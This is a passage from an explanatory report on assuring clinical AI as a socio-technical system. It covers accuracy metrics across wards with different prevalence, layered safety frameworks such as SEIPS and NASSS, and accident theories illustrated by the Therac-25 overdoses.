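# Assuring healthcare AI as a socio-technical system, and how failures spread through it

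## Why an accurate clinical AI tool can still be unsafe

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from data and that clinicians or patients use in diagnosis, treatment or record-keeping. Image-reading tools mark a suspected stroke on a brain scan or a suspicious mole in a photograph. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release from the MHRA, the country's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Risk scores turn a patient's record into a number, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next few hours. Decision support built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answers a clinician's question in sentences. Note-writing tools draft the record of a consultation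 from its audio. A newer kind of tool acts first, and people monitor it. One example, described in STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, is a chatbot from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions.

Developers mostly test clinical AI tools away from the places where they will be used. Mark Sujan, a specialist in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), observes in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare* that most healthcare AI has been tested only retrospectively, in isolation and on high-quality data. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) cites Meimandi and colleagues, who counted evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and found that 83% assessed technical correctness and 5% assessed behaviour over time.

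The socio-technical approach assesses the whole socio-technical system rather than the AI tool alone. This system consists of the people, tasks, technology, organisation and outside rules that together produce an outcome. This report divides it into five layers: data and model; software and interface; clinicians; workflow and organisation; and outside rules and pressures. Several published models use different divisions. A cascade is a sequence in which a fault in one layer causes or worsens a fault in another. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as an alarm that nobody has time to answer.

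Harm here means injury, delay, unfair treatment or another loss that reaches a patient. Medical usage is often narrower. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, gives the common definition as unintended physical or emotional injury from medical care that requires extra monitoring, treatment or a hospital stay, or that ends in death. Moving a patient down a waiting list because of a biased score may therefore count as harm only under the wider definition. Assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It often takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

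### What the accuracy figures measure

For a tool that either raises an alarm or stays silent, sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom it raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of well patients for whom it stays silent. Both are calculated from patients whose condition is already known. A nurse responding to an alarm does not yet know whether the patient is ill, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true.

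Most tools produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 means every ill patient scores higher than every well one.

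AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would not change, but a patient correctly given a 30% risk would now be given 15% and might fall below the level at which doctors would treat. AUC therefore does not measure calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, argues that a model with high AUC, poor calibration and no benefit over existing practice is not ready for clinical use. Models with similar AUCs can also differ in how often they can reliably rule a disease in or out. Young-Tak Kim and Synho Do, whose work appears in Mass General Brigham's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making*, therefore ask whether a model meets reliability targets that its users set beforehand,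 with separate targets for ruling a disease in and ruling it out.

### One model on two wards

Suppose a hospital installs a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on a ward where 5% of patients are ill. It then extends the tool to other wards, where 1% are ill. Per 1,000 patients the results are these:

| | 5% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 10 |
| True alarms | 40 | 8 |
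| Missed patients | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135, about 30% | 8 of 107, about 7.5% |
| All patients classified correctly | 89.5% | 89.9% |

With prevalence *p* (the share of patients who are ill), the positive predictive value is sensitivity × *p*, divided by the sum of sensitivity × *p* and (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). As *p* falls, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. The same model has the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC on both groups of wards, and its overall accuracy is slightly higher on the second. A tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate there. But staff on the second group of wards now answer about twelve false alarms for every true one, up from between two and three.

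Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many needless checks staff would accept to find one ill patient. Suppose they would accept nine. On the first ward, the tool finds 40 ill patients, which would justify 360 needless checks, and it leads to only 95. On the later wards, it finds 8, which would justify 72, but it leads to 99, so by the hospital's own standard it would be better switched off. Statisticians call this balance net benefit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains how to plot it across thresholds, which lets a hospital compare a model with treating everyone or no one. A higher threshold might make the tool worth using on the low-risk wards, but it would miss more patients. Someone would first have to notice that the threshold needed changing and have the authority to change it.

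### From the output to the patient

So far only the mix of patients has changed. The rest of the argument covers what happens after the tool produces its output, because an output causes harm only when someone acts on it or fails to act.

A wrong output may be caught before it reaches the patient, which is called interception. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten of the wrong doses that a language model proposes, one in ten gets through. If a hurried colleague catches only half, five times as many wrong doses reach patients, even though the model is the same. Regulators rely heavily on interception. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, but the journal says this approach rests on a "fragile assumption" about what busy clinicians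 can do.

An accurate tool can still be unsafe if clinicians accept its advice when other evidence should make them doubt it, a tendency called automation bias. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Adding a second checker helps less if both checkers read the same faulty AI-drafted note. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

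A correct output may do no good, because staff may not act on it. If tired staff on the first ward answer only half of the alarms, roughly at random, they find 20 of the 50 ill patients. The ward's sensitivity is then 40%, although the tool's is still 80%.

An accurate prediction can also cause harm. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients will survive only a short time after a demanding treatment. Doctors stop offering them the treatment, which would have given them some extra months, and they die sooner, so the prediction comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) mathematically describes a set of models whose use harms a group of patients, but whose discrimination (the ability to tell apart patients who will fare differently) still looks good after outcomes worsen. The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated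 both before and after its introduction was useless for decisions, in the sense that it did not change patients' outcomes. If doctors had acted on its predictions and changed those outcomes, the predictions would no longer have matched them. Such a model could still have been useful in other ways, such as saving time.

Two hospitals can therefore use the same model, with the same accuracy, and cause different amounts of harm. Measuring the model alone cannot reveal this difference, and in that sense safety is a property of the whole system.

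Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. They gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which differed in what the models received along with each question. A radiologist had labelled the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay, so these high-risk errors could be counted separately. With the question alone, the models averaged 73.5% correct answers and 12.0% high-risk errors. When they also received a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the answer, correct answers rose to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell to 2.6%.

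The team also tried two ways of automatically retrieving material from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. The multi-step method was more accurate than the single-step one (78.1% against 76.0%), but it produced more high-risk errors (10.3% against 9.6%) and more cases in which a model kept giving a risky wrong answer under repeated questioning (8.0% against 5.7%). Over the whole experiment, the experimental condition accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk error, and model family accounted for 8%.

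That 45% probably overstates the case. In two of the six conditions, the model received an explanation written with knowledge of the answer, which no hospital can provide for a real patient. In the largest contrast, accuracy and safety improved together, and the gap in high-risk error between the two look-up methods is one or two questions out of 200. The experiment also included no clinicians who might have caught the errors. Still, it gives good reason to think that how often a language model makes dangerous errors depends on what a hospital connects it to, and a buyer cannot learn that from the supplier's test score.

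### From coal mining to the hospital

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how it arose in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations. The newly nationalised mines were mechanising, but productivity was not rising to match, and absenteeism averaged 20%. In the mechanised "longwall" method, many men each did a single task while supervisors coordinated them. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners in a new seam, the Haighmoor, had instead formed small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high.

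Trist and Bamforth concluded that results depend on the fit between people and equipment, so one should study the whole work system before studying individual jobs. The Haighmoor coal seam is a loose test of that conclusion, because better roof control had made a shorter coal face possible there, so the technology had changed along with the organisation. But work at the seam did show that a machine doesn't dictate one way of working. Trist later called hospitals "inherently socio-technical".

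*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the view for AI. It argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system interact and can't be determined by examining each part separately. Accidents can therefore happen even when every component meets its specification. The paper treats good scores on benchmarks, fairness measures or robustness tests as necessary, but these scores describe only a component and can't show that the whole system is safe.

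One of Kroll and colleagues' cases closely resembles the two wards. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem new to the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. In the airliner it worked differently in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. Cases like this show that a component with a good record can be involved in a disaster, but they can't show how often this happens, because Kroll and colleagues selected them from among disasters. They also want safety engineering to aim at eliminating defined losses, which is a stricter standard than medicine can usually meet. No screening service catches every cancer, so health care has to decide what losses are acceptable.

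Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, a British health charity, has put the same view to policymakers. In *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, written for the MHRA's website, Dixon (2026) says that AI in real use is less a bounded product than "a 'socio-technical' activity used by and for humans". Dixon assigns to the MHRA the questions of whether a model is safe and accurate and stays so as it adapts. Whether staff can use the tool as intended, whether they resort to unsafe workarounds, and whether the tool shifts care into other settings may be outside the MHRA's remit. Those questions are left to evaluations by researchers and local services, and Dixon calls the local ones very mixed in quality, with strong incentives to overclaim.

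According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the MHRA does not regulate note-writing tools as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review. But England's health safety investigators have opened an inquiry into the use of such tools in hospitals, and HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) describes the safety implications as "not fully understood".

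### Two objections

A sceptic may object that all this is also true of infusion pumps and lifts, and that we learn little about any one technology from a claim that fits them all. Kroll and colleagues agree that AI is not exceptional. They argue that believing it is new has led developers to neglect ordinary engineering discipline, such as writing down what a system must do before building it. They point to site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep complicated and ever-changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and hold back new features once a service has reached that limit.

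Although the claim is general, it has a practical consequence: a hospital needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients and how many alarms its own staff answer, and a supplier can't provide either figure. AI may also differ from other technologies in degree. HTN quotes Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert body on which Dixon sits, as finding that AI products may "iterate rapidly" and "perform differently in different settings". The objection does apply to writing that goes no further than the general claim, because advice to consider the whole system doesn't help on a ward until someone identifies the dangerous interaction and a way to control it.

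The other, harder objection is that a system has no boundary if it includes staffing, procurement, incentives and what Kroll and colleagues call "political-economic forces", and nobody can assess something without a boundary. They concede that the boundary is "often fungible and resistant to firm definition". They propose starting with the losses to avoid and including as much of the system as could lead to them. If the loss is that a patient with sepsis receives antibiotics late, the analysis has to cover the score, the alarm, the nurse's workload and how the message reaches a doctor. It can leave out the hospital's billing software until someone shows how billing could cause the delay. An assurance argument likewise limits its claims to one use in one setting and gives the evidence for each. Trist's original unit was bounded in much the same way, as a work group with its equipment and a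 recognised purpose.

This makes assessment possible but doesn't guarantee that the boundary is correct. Someone still has to choose which losses count. A hospital that lists late antibiotics but not needless ones will draw a different boundary from one that lists both. Kroll and colleagues want these definitions open to democratic discussion, and they warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame it sets.

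### What model tests are still for

Accuracy testing is still necessary. A model with an AUC close to 0.5 is no use even on a well-run ward, and a test on stored records can show this before any patient is at risk. *Beyond AUC* sets out a sensible order: estimate discrimination on the development data with a correction for optimism, check discrimination and calibration on independent data, then assess whether the model has a net benefit over existing practice. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) places this work in a longer sequence, taken from earlier researchers, that runs from a model's capabilities through its interaction with people to its effects on the wider system. A poor result at the first stage can be enough to reject a tool, but a good result only justifies testing it at the next stage.

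Model tests also supply numbers that the later stages need. Estimating the alarm load on a ward requires the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and setting a sensible threshold requires knowing its calibration. Performance also changes as patients, practice or data change, which is called drift. A hospital can't tell how far performance has drifted after a year unless it measured the model when it went live.

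## Models of health care as a layered system

To assess a whole clinical system, a hospital first has to decide what the system's parts are. Health informatics researchers have proposed several models for dividing it up. Most of these researchers had electronic health records or home-monitoring devices in mind, and others have since applied their models to AI.

### Coiera's layers and Sittig and Singh's dimensions

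The simplest model comes from Enrico Coiera, an informatics researcher, who in 2015 described four nested layers: an algorithm, the computer program that contains it, the human-computer interaction through which people use the program, and the socio-technical system around them all. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) adapts these layers to AI tools for doctors in poorer countries. One of its examples is a tool that distinguishes strokes due to a clot from strokes due to bleeding, to help decide who should travel by air ambulance. The tool performed well, but it would make almost no difference to patients in a region without emergency helicopters. The outer layer also limits which designs are workable in the inner ones. If clinics have only basic laboratory tests, an algorithm that needs others is useless there, even if it performed well elsewhere.

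Coiera's outermost layer is very broad because it includes staffing, hospital policy and national law. Sittig and Singh (2010), in *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, instead use eight dimensions, three of them technical. They describe the eight as interdependent and reject any order or hierarchy among them, so a change in one may affect any other. Researchers have used the model to build self-assessment guides that hospitals can use to check the high-risk parts of their electronic records, as *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* describes.

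### One lost connection, eight dimensions

*Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) applies Sittig and Singh's model to an incident in a heart intensive care unit in January 2026. The system that failed was a central surveillance system, a non-AI system that displays and stores the vital signs of many patients at once.

The system lost its connection to its server at about 11 am and again at about 1 pm. Both times, it stopped showing and recording live data without alerting staff. They found out at 4 pm, when they tried to review the recordings. A specially trained colleague followed the restart instructions, but the command had no effect and then the screen froze. The IT department eventually restarted the main computer. Jabin found no confirmed injury, but could not fully assess the effect on patients because of the missing data. The outage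 was a hazard because a dangerous heart rhythm could have gone unnoticed.

| Dimension | What it covers | In the heart unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | The equipment and programs that run clinical applications | The central system lost its server connection |
| Clinical content | The text, numbers and images in those applications | Vital signs were missing, both live and stored |
| Human-computer interface | Whatever users see, touch or hear | The restart command produced no response, then the screen froze |
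| People | Everyone involved, from developers to patients | A trained user followed the instructions correctly, without success |
| Workflow and communication | The steps by which care gets done | Staff called IT only after finding a gap in the recordings |
| Internal organisational features | Policies, procedures and culture | The ward depended on IT for recovery |
| External rules and regulations | Outside requirements that help or constrain the rest | Continuous heart monitoring is a regulatory expectation, which the failure undermined |
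| Measurement and monitoring | Checks on the intended and unintended effects of the technology | Nothing automatically detected the lost connection |

Jabin's version has two more rows, one for system configuration (there was no backup arrangement) and one for outcomes.

The table helps to explain how a dropped connection went unnoticed for five hours. If an alert had sounded at 11 am, staff could have relied more on bedside observation, and IT might have fixed the fault before it recurred at 1 pm. If the bedside equipment had stored its own data, staff could have checked afterwards for anything they had missed. A working restart command would have shortened the last part of the episode. These changes would not have prevented the original server fault, but each would have made it less dangerous. Adding an AI tool that predicted deterioration from the same server's data would not have helped,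 because it would have lost its input at the same time.

The remedies also interact. Jabin recommends automatic alerts for lost connections, but warns that intensive care units already have so many alarms that adding more can make staff less responsive. A fix under "measurement and monitoring" may therefore create a problem under "people".

Jabin also classified the incident under four other schemes and reports that all five pointed to a failure of the system rather than the staff. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single author applied all five schemes to the same short incident report. The report already mentioned the missing alerts and the failed restart, so the schemes organised these facts, and may have made them harder to overlook, but did not uncover them. People given a table with eight rows also tend to fill in all eight, and not every row here contains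 a cause. The "people" row records that someone did the right thing, and the row on external rules says little more than that monitoring is expected.

The choice of classification scheme can still affect what a hospital learns. The heart-unit incident was primarily a "documentation/information" incident under the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety, but a loss of system availability followed by a failed recovery under a scheme designed for health technology. A manager who counted incidents by the first label alone could easily miss a pattern of server failures.

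### SEIPS: from the work system to outcomes

Sittig and Singh's dimensions don't cover patient outcomes separately, so Jabin had to add a row for them. The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS), a family of models that began at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, includes outcomes. According to *SEIPS 3.0* (Carayon, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020), the first version, published in 2006, combined Avedis Donabedian's scheme for judging the quality of care by its structure, process and outcome with an earlier model of the work system. In that model, a person at the centre performs tasks, using tools and technology, in an organisation and a physical environment.

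In SEIPS, the work system replaces Donabedian's "structure". It shapes the process, meaning the care people give and receive, and the process leads to outcomes for both patients and staff. Staff outcomes include stress and burnout, so an alarm that catches more sepsis but exhausts the nurses would count as both a gain and a loss. Outcomes also feed back into the work system, because people change how they work when they see results.

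Later versions changed different parts of this model:

- **SEIPS 2.0** treats patients and families as people who do some of the work of care, alone or together with professionals. Holden, Carayon, Gurses and colleagues (2013), in *SEIPS 2.0*, added three concepts. Configuration concerns which people and factors interact in a particular situation, engagement concerns who takes part in an activity, and adaptation concerns how the system changes in response to events or new practices.
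- **SEIPS 3.0** follows the patient between care settings over time. Carayon and colleagues point out that older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, see seven different physicians on average. An error in an AI-drafted hospital letter might do its damage weeks later in a family doctor's surgery, where an analysis confined to the hospital would not find it.
- **SEIPS 101** is a simplified version for people without training in the field. It reduces the work system to people, environment, tools and tasks (PETT) and comes with seven practical tools, including a checklist called the PETT scan.

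NHS England's official guidance on SEIPS, the *SEIPS quick reference and work system explorer* (2022), combines versions 2.0 and 101 for use in the health service. Kushniruk and Kaufman (2025), in *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, describe SEIPS as widely used.

### Blood-ordering advice at Asan Medical Center

In *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows*, Park, Ock and colleagues (2026) applied SEIPS 101 to a machine-learning tool at Asan Medical Center, a 2,764-bed hospital in Seoul, before the tool was introduced more widely. The tool recommends how much blood to have ready for a patient undergoing chest surgery. It adjusts the number of units to the patient, whereas traditional schedules set a fixed number for each type of operation.

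After a pilot session, the researchers held two group discussions with 14 staff in total (five doctors, six nurses and three blood-bank workers). Participants worked through a diagram of the transfusion process, learned about the tool, and sorted their expectations on sticky notes under the four PETT headings. The researchers condensed 189 statements into 61 core ideas, 21 about existing practice and 40 about the tool, and recorded roughly how many people in each group had raised each idea.

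The discussions revealed problems that predated any AI. One participant said that colleagues routinely ordered three units of red cells even when they did not end up using them. A blood-bank worker said that these unnecessary reservations made the hospital's stock look plentiful to the central blood supplier, but left little usable blood in an emergency.

Both groups expected the tool to reduce differences between doctors' ordering habits, and both thought its accuracy and its connection to the electronic record would be crucial. They also expected extra checking. Staff knew what to prepare under a fixed standard of two or three packs, but one participant feared that if one patient needed eight and the next five, nurses might have to confirm the number with the doctor each time.

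Opinion on waste was divided. In one group, at least four of the six members thought the tool might increase the amount of blood returned or thrown away, for instance by overestimating what patients needed. In the other group, which included all three blood-bank workers, the only recorded view on this point was that waste would fall.

These are forecasts by 14 people at one hospital about a tool they had not yet used in care. The researchers worked at the same hospital but did not supervise the participants. The participants had no dominant view about the tool's effects on work processes or outcomes, which are the parts of SEIPS closest to the patient. The study therefore can't show whether the tool is safe. It did give the hospital specific things to measure after introducing the tool, such as the number of confirmation calls and the number of units returned.

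### NASSS: why technologies are abandoned

The Asan participants were partly predicting whether colleagues would use the tool at all, which is the main subject of the NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability). Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Beyond Adoption* from a review of 28 earlier frameworks and from six British technology programmes, which they followed for up to three years. They observed for more than 400 hours and conducted 165 interviews.

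NASSS has seven domains:

1. the illness or condition;
2. the technology;
3. the value proposition, meaning what the technology is worth and to whom;
4. the people expected to adopt it, including staff, patients and family carers;
5. the organisation;
6. the wider context, such as policy, law and finance;
7. how all of these adapt to one another over time.

Users rate the challenges in each domain as simple, complicated or complex. A complicated challenge has many interacting parts. A complex one is also unpredictable and hard to break into parts.

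One of the six programmes offered video consultations in several clinics. At one hospital trust, all three participating services used Skype. By the end of the study, the services for young adults with diabetes and for cancer surgery were holding about 20% of their follow-up appointments by video, but the service for diabetes in pregnancy had stopped using it. Its patients typically saw several clinicians across departments and carried their own paper notes, so a clinician on a video call did not have the notes. The difference in uptake came from the condition and from how the clinic organised its work.

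Adoption matters to safety because an unused tool can't protect anyone, and a tool that people use reluctantly may create new dangers. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe how one problem typically leads to another. Slow software, for example, can greatly increase staff workload, which sometimes forces staff into workarounds that affect safety, and the organisation's reputation may then suffer. This is a cascade in the sense used earlier, although they mainly set out to explain failed programmes rather than injuries.

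NASSS comes closer to a prediction than the other models do. In the six programmes, complicated challenges made implementation difficult but not impossible, whereas technologies facing complexity in several domains "rarely, if ever, became mainstreamed". But those programmes helped shape the framework, so they aren't an independent test of it. It is also somewhat circular to call a programme complex because its course is unpredictable and then use that complexity to explain its failure. The researchers found the framework promising when they and their colleagues applied it to other programmes, but they called for further testing. *Factors that influence the implementation of AI-driven lifestyle monitoring in long-term care* has since applied it to AI, using the seven domains to structure interviews.

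### A pathway with five control points

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) proposes a pathway for tracing one AI error, step by step, towards a patient, which none of these models was designed to do. The pathway starts with an upstream vulnerability, such as a badly chosen prediction target, unrepresentative data or a software change. This may appear in the AI's behaviour as a wrong classification, an omission or unjustified confidence. In the next stage, human and workflow mediation, staff accept, question, delay, ignore or verify the output. Their response may alter a decision or the wider system, for example by changing treatment, referrals or the allocation of resources, and the last stage is harm.

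Each stage has a control point, which the authors call a gate, with people responsible for it and conditions that should trigger action:

| Stage | Control point | Responsible | Example of a trigger and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | Validate the prediction target, data and measurements | Developer or data steward; clinical owner | Unexplained change in the data: hold deployment and investigate |
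| AI behaviour | Test on local patients; define when the tool should give no answer | Developer; deploying organisation | Performance outside set limits for a patient group: restrict or suspend use |
| Human and workflow mediation | Test reactions to wrong advice; settle who checks outputs | Workflow owner; human-factors and clinical leaders | Unsafe reliance or unanswered outputs: redesign alerts and clarify roles |
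| Decision or system effect | Check that services can absorb the resulting work | Clinical service; operations; quality and safety staff | Longer waits: change the threshold or add capacity |
| Harm | Report incidents in enough detail to learn from them | Safety or AI governance team; system owner; developer | Serious or repeated event: contain it, report it, correct or withdraw the tool |

Sebin and Karaman Sebin stress that real events may skip stages, branch or loop back. Harm can also begin with a correct output. Suppose a specialist clinic can see 40 patients a week and receives 35 referrals. A new screening tool correctly identifies more people who need the clinic, and referrals rise to 50. The queue grows by ten a week, so after twelve weeks 120 people are waiting and each new patient faces a three-week delay, including those whose doctors would have referred them without the tool.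 The fourth control point should catch the problem, because it requires someone to estimate the extra referrals beforehand and monitor waiting times afterwards.

The fifth control point, incident reporting, differs from the others because it comes after harm has occurred and can only protect later patients. The paper calls for reports that record the software version, the input and output, what the user did and, where possible, how many patients were exposed to the tool. That last figure is needed to calculate an incident rate.

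### What the models add, and what they lack

The models suit different purposes. Sittig and Singh's is the most useful for locating a technical fault, because it separates infrastructure, content and interface, all of which SEIPS 101 puts under "tools". In the Asan study, that one heading covered the algorithm's accuracy, speed and screen layout, and whether people trusted it. SEIPS is better for connecting working conditions with results for patients and staff. NASSS covers matters that a safety analyst might leave out, such as who pays and whether the tool is worth having. Of these models, only the five-stage pathway assigns a responsible person and a planned response to each step.

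Most of these models classify causes without estimating how much each one matters. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, observed nursing staff in an American hospital for 53 hours and used a PETT scan to identify 78 barriers to introducing robots. The scan shows which part of the work system each barrier belongs to, but not how much difference removing it would make. Similarly, the heart unit can't tell from Jabin's table whether to spend its money first on a backup server or on a disconnection alert. To decide, it would need to know how often connections fail, how long staff take to notice and how often a patient deteriorates in the meantime. Explaining how several causes combine takes a theory of accidents such as STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts can use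 methods such as STPA and FRAM to look for dangerous combinations in advance.

The pathway specifies what to measure but leaves the most difficult numbers to the hospital. One of its triggers is an alert burden "beyond local tolerance", and each hospital has to decide what that means. Sebin and Karaman Sebin reasonably argue that acceptable rates depend on the tool's use, the staffing and the alternatives. But a hospital under pressure could set its tolerance to match its current performance. The authors chose their supporting literature without a systematic search and state that nobody has prospectively validated the template.

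New models are appearing faster than tests of the old ones. Karraz and Shahin's *MDEF-AI* (2026), published a month before the pathway, proposes another framework on the grounds that NASSS and similar models do not cover the full route from a tool's design to patient safety. They suggest that clinicians may treat the absence of an AI alert as evidence that a patient is well, without considering how often the tool misses cases. This idea, which they call "AI omission trust", is specific and testable, but they have not yet tested it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in health care organisations, many with limited real-world applicability. They conclude that research should next establish whether putting such structures in place reduces safety events and patient harm, because the evidence on this remains limited.

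## How accident theory explains combined failures

Accident theories try to explain how several small faults, each harmless alone, can together injure someone. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that a model's assumptions shape how investigators analyse an incident, and therefore what they find. For example, an investigator who sees an accident as a chain of events, like falling dominoes, will look for the event that started it.

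The psychologist James Reason, the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineers Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson each developed an influential theory of accidents. They disagree about what a cascade is and therefore how to stop one. One series of accidents from the 1980s illustrates all four theories.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The machine contained no AI, but its software had taken over safety functions from hardware, and the staff who used it had good reason to think it safe.

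The Therac-25 worked in two modes. For shallow tumours, it directed an electron beam into the body. For deeper ones, it used a beam current about 100 times greater to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that evened them out and absorbed much of their strength. A turntable rotated the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that physically block an unsafe action) to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, so the same computer both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

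In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, went back to correct it, and pressed the return key several times to confirm the other settings. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a programming flaw meant it could miss corrections made during that time. The screen showed the settings as verified. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and the display indicated that the patient had received 6 of 202 units of radiation. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, the normal response to such a pause.

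The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Simulations later suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who also died.

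### Reason: holes that line up

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, procedures and attentive staff all have weaknesses, or holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. One hole normally does no damage because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up, so in this model a cascade is a hazard passing through one defence after another. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) reports that the model took about ten years to develop and owed much to Reason's colleague John Wreathall.

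Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as slips and breaches of procedure, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, procedure writers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. They can provoke errors, as understaffing does, or leave lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

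The typing slip at Tyler was an active failure, but pressing "P" hardly counts as one because it was normal practice. The missing interlocks, the unexplained message and the broken audio monitor were latent conditions, and retraining the operator would not have fixed any of them. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if you swat them one by one. He recommends draining the swamp they breed in, by which he means correcting the latent conditions.

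Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failure is random. This is a fair criticism of the picture, in which the holes seem to move independently, but less fair to the text, where Reason writes that mishaps are "far from being random" and fall into recurrent patterns. The picture also doesn't show that a single latent condition, such as a shortage of nurses on a ward, can open holes in every slice at once.

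### Perrow: complexity and tight coupling

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures that occurred there. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading instrument readings, and the operators' trained response made matters worse.

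Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, attributes combined failures to two system properties. In a system with high interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee, for instance because several functions share one component. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another with little delay, slack or chance of substitution, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. When a system has both properties to a high degree, Perrow considers an occasional accident inevitable, and in that sense "normal", although it may be very rare. In this account, a cascade is an unexpected interaction between small failures that spreads because nothing slows it down.

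The Therac-25 had both complex interactions and tight coupling. Few people would have expected typing speed to affect the dose, and the overdose took less than a second. But Perrow reserves the term "system accident" for cases in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, so he excludes Bhopal and Chernobyl. He would probably exclude the Therac-25 too, because AECL removed interlocks and then dismissed reports of injury. Leveson and Turner use the term more broadly, for any accident that arises from complex interactions.

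Perrow lists hospitals and medical equipment among complex, tightly coupled systems. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book from the US government's patient-safety website, describes many health care organisations as complex but only hospitals as tightly coupled. To some extent a hospital can choose how tightly to couple an AI tool to care. If the tool's draft prescriptions wait for a signature, there is much more time to notice a mistake than if they go straight to the pharmacy. Perrow favours loosening and simplifying dangerous systems over adding safeguards, and cites Scott Sagan's argument that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good.

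The theory is hard to refute because an accident can be inevitable but rare, so years without one are consistent with it. Perrow reports some evidence against pessimism. Many computer systems failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. He also complains that investigators who find two conditions present after an accident seldom look for plants that had both conditions and no accident. The same complaint applies equally to theories of accidents based on famous disasters.

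### Rasmussen: migration towards the boundary

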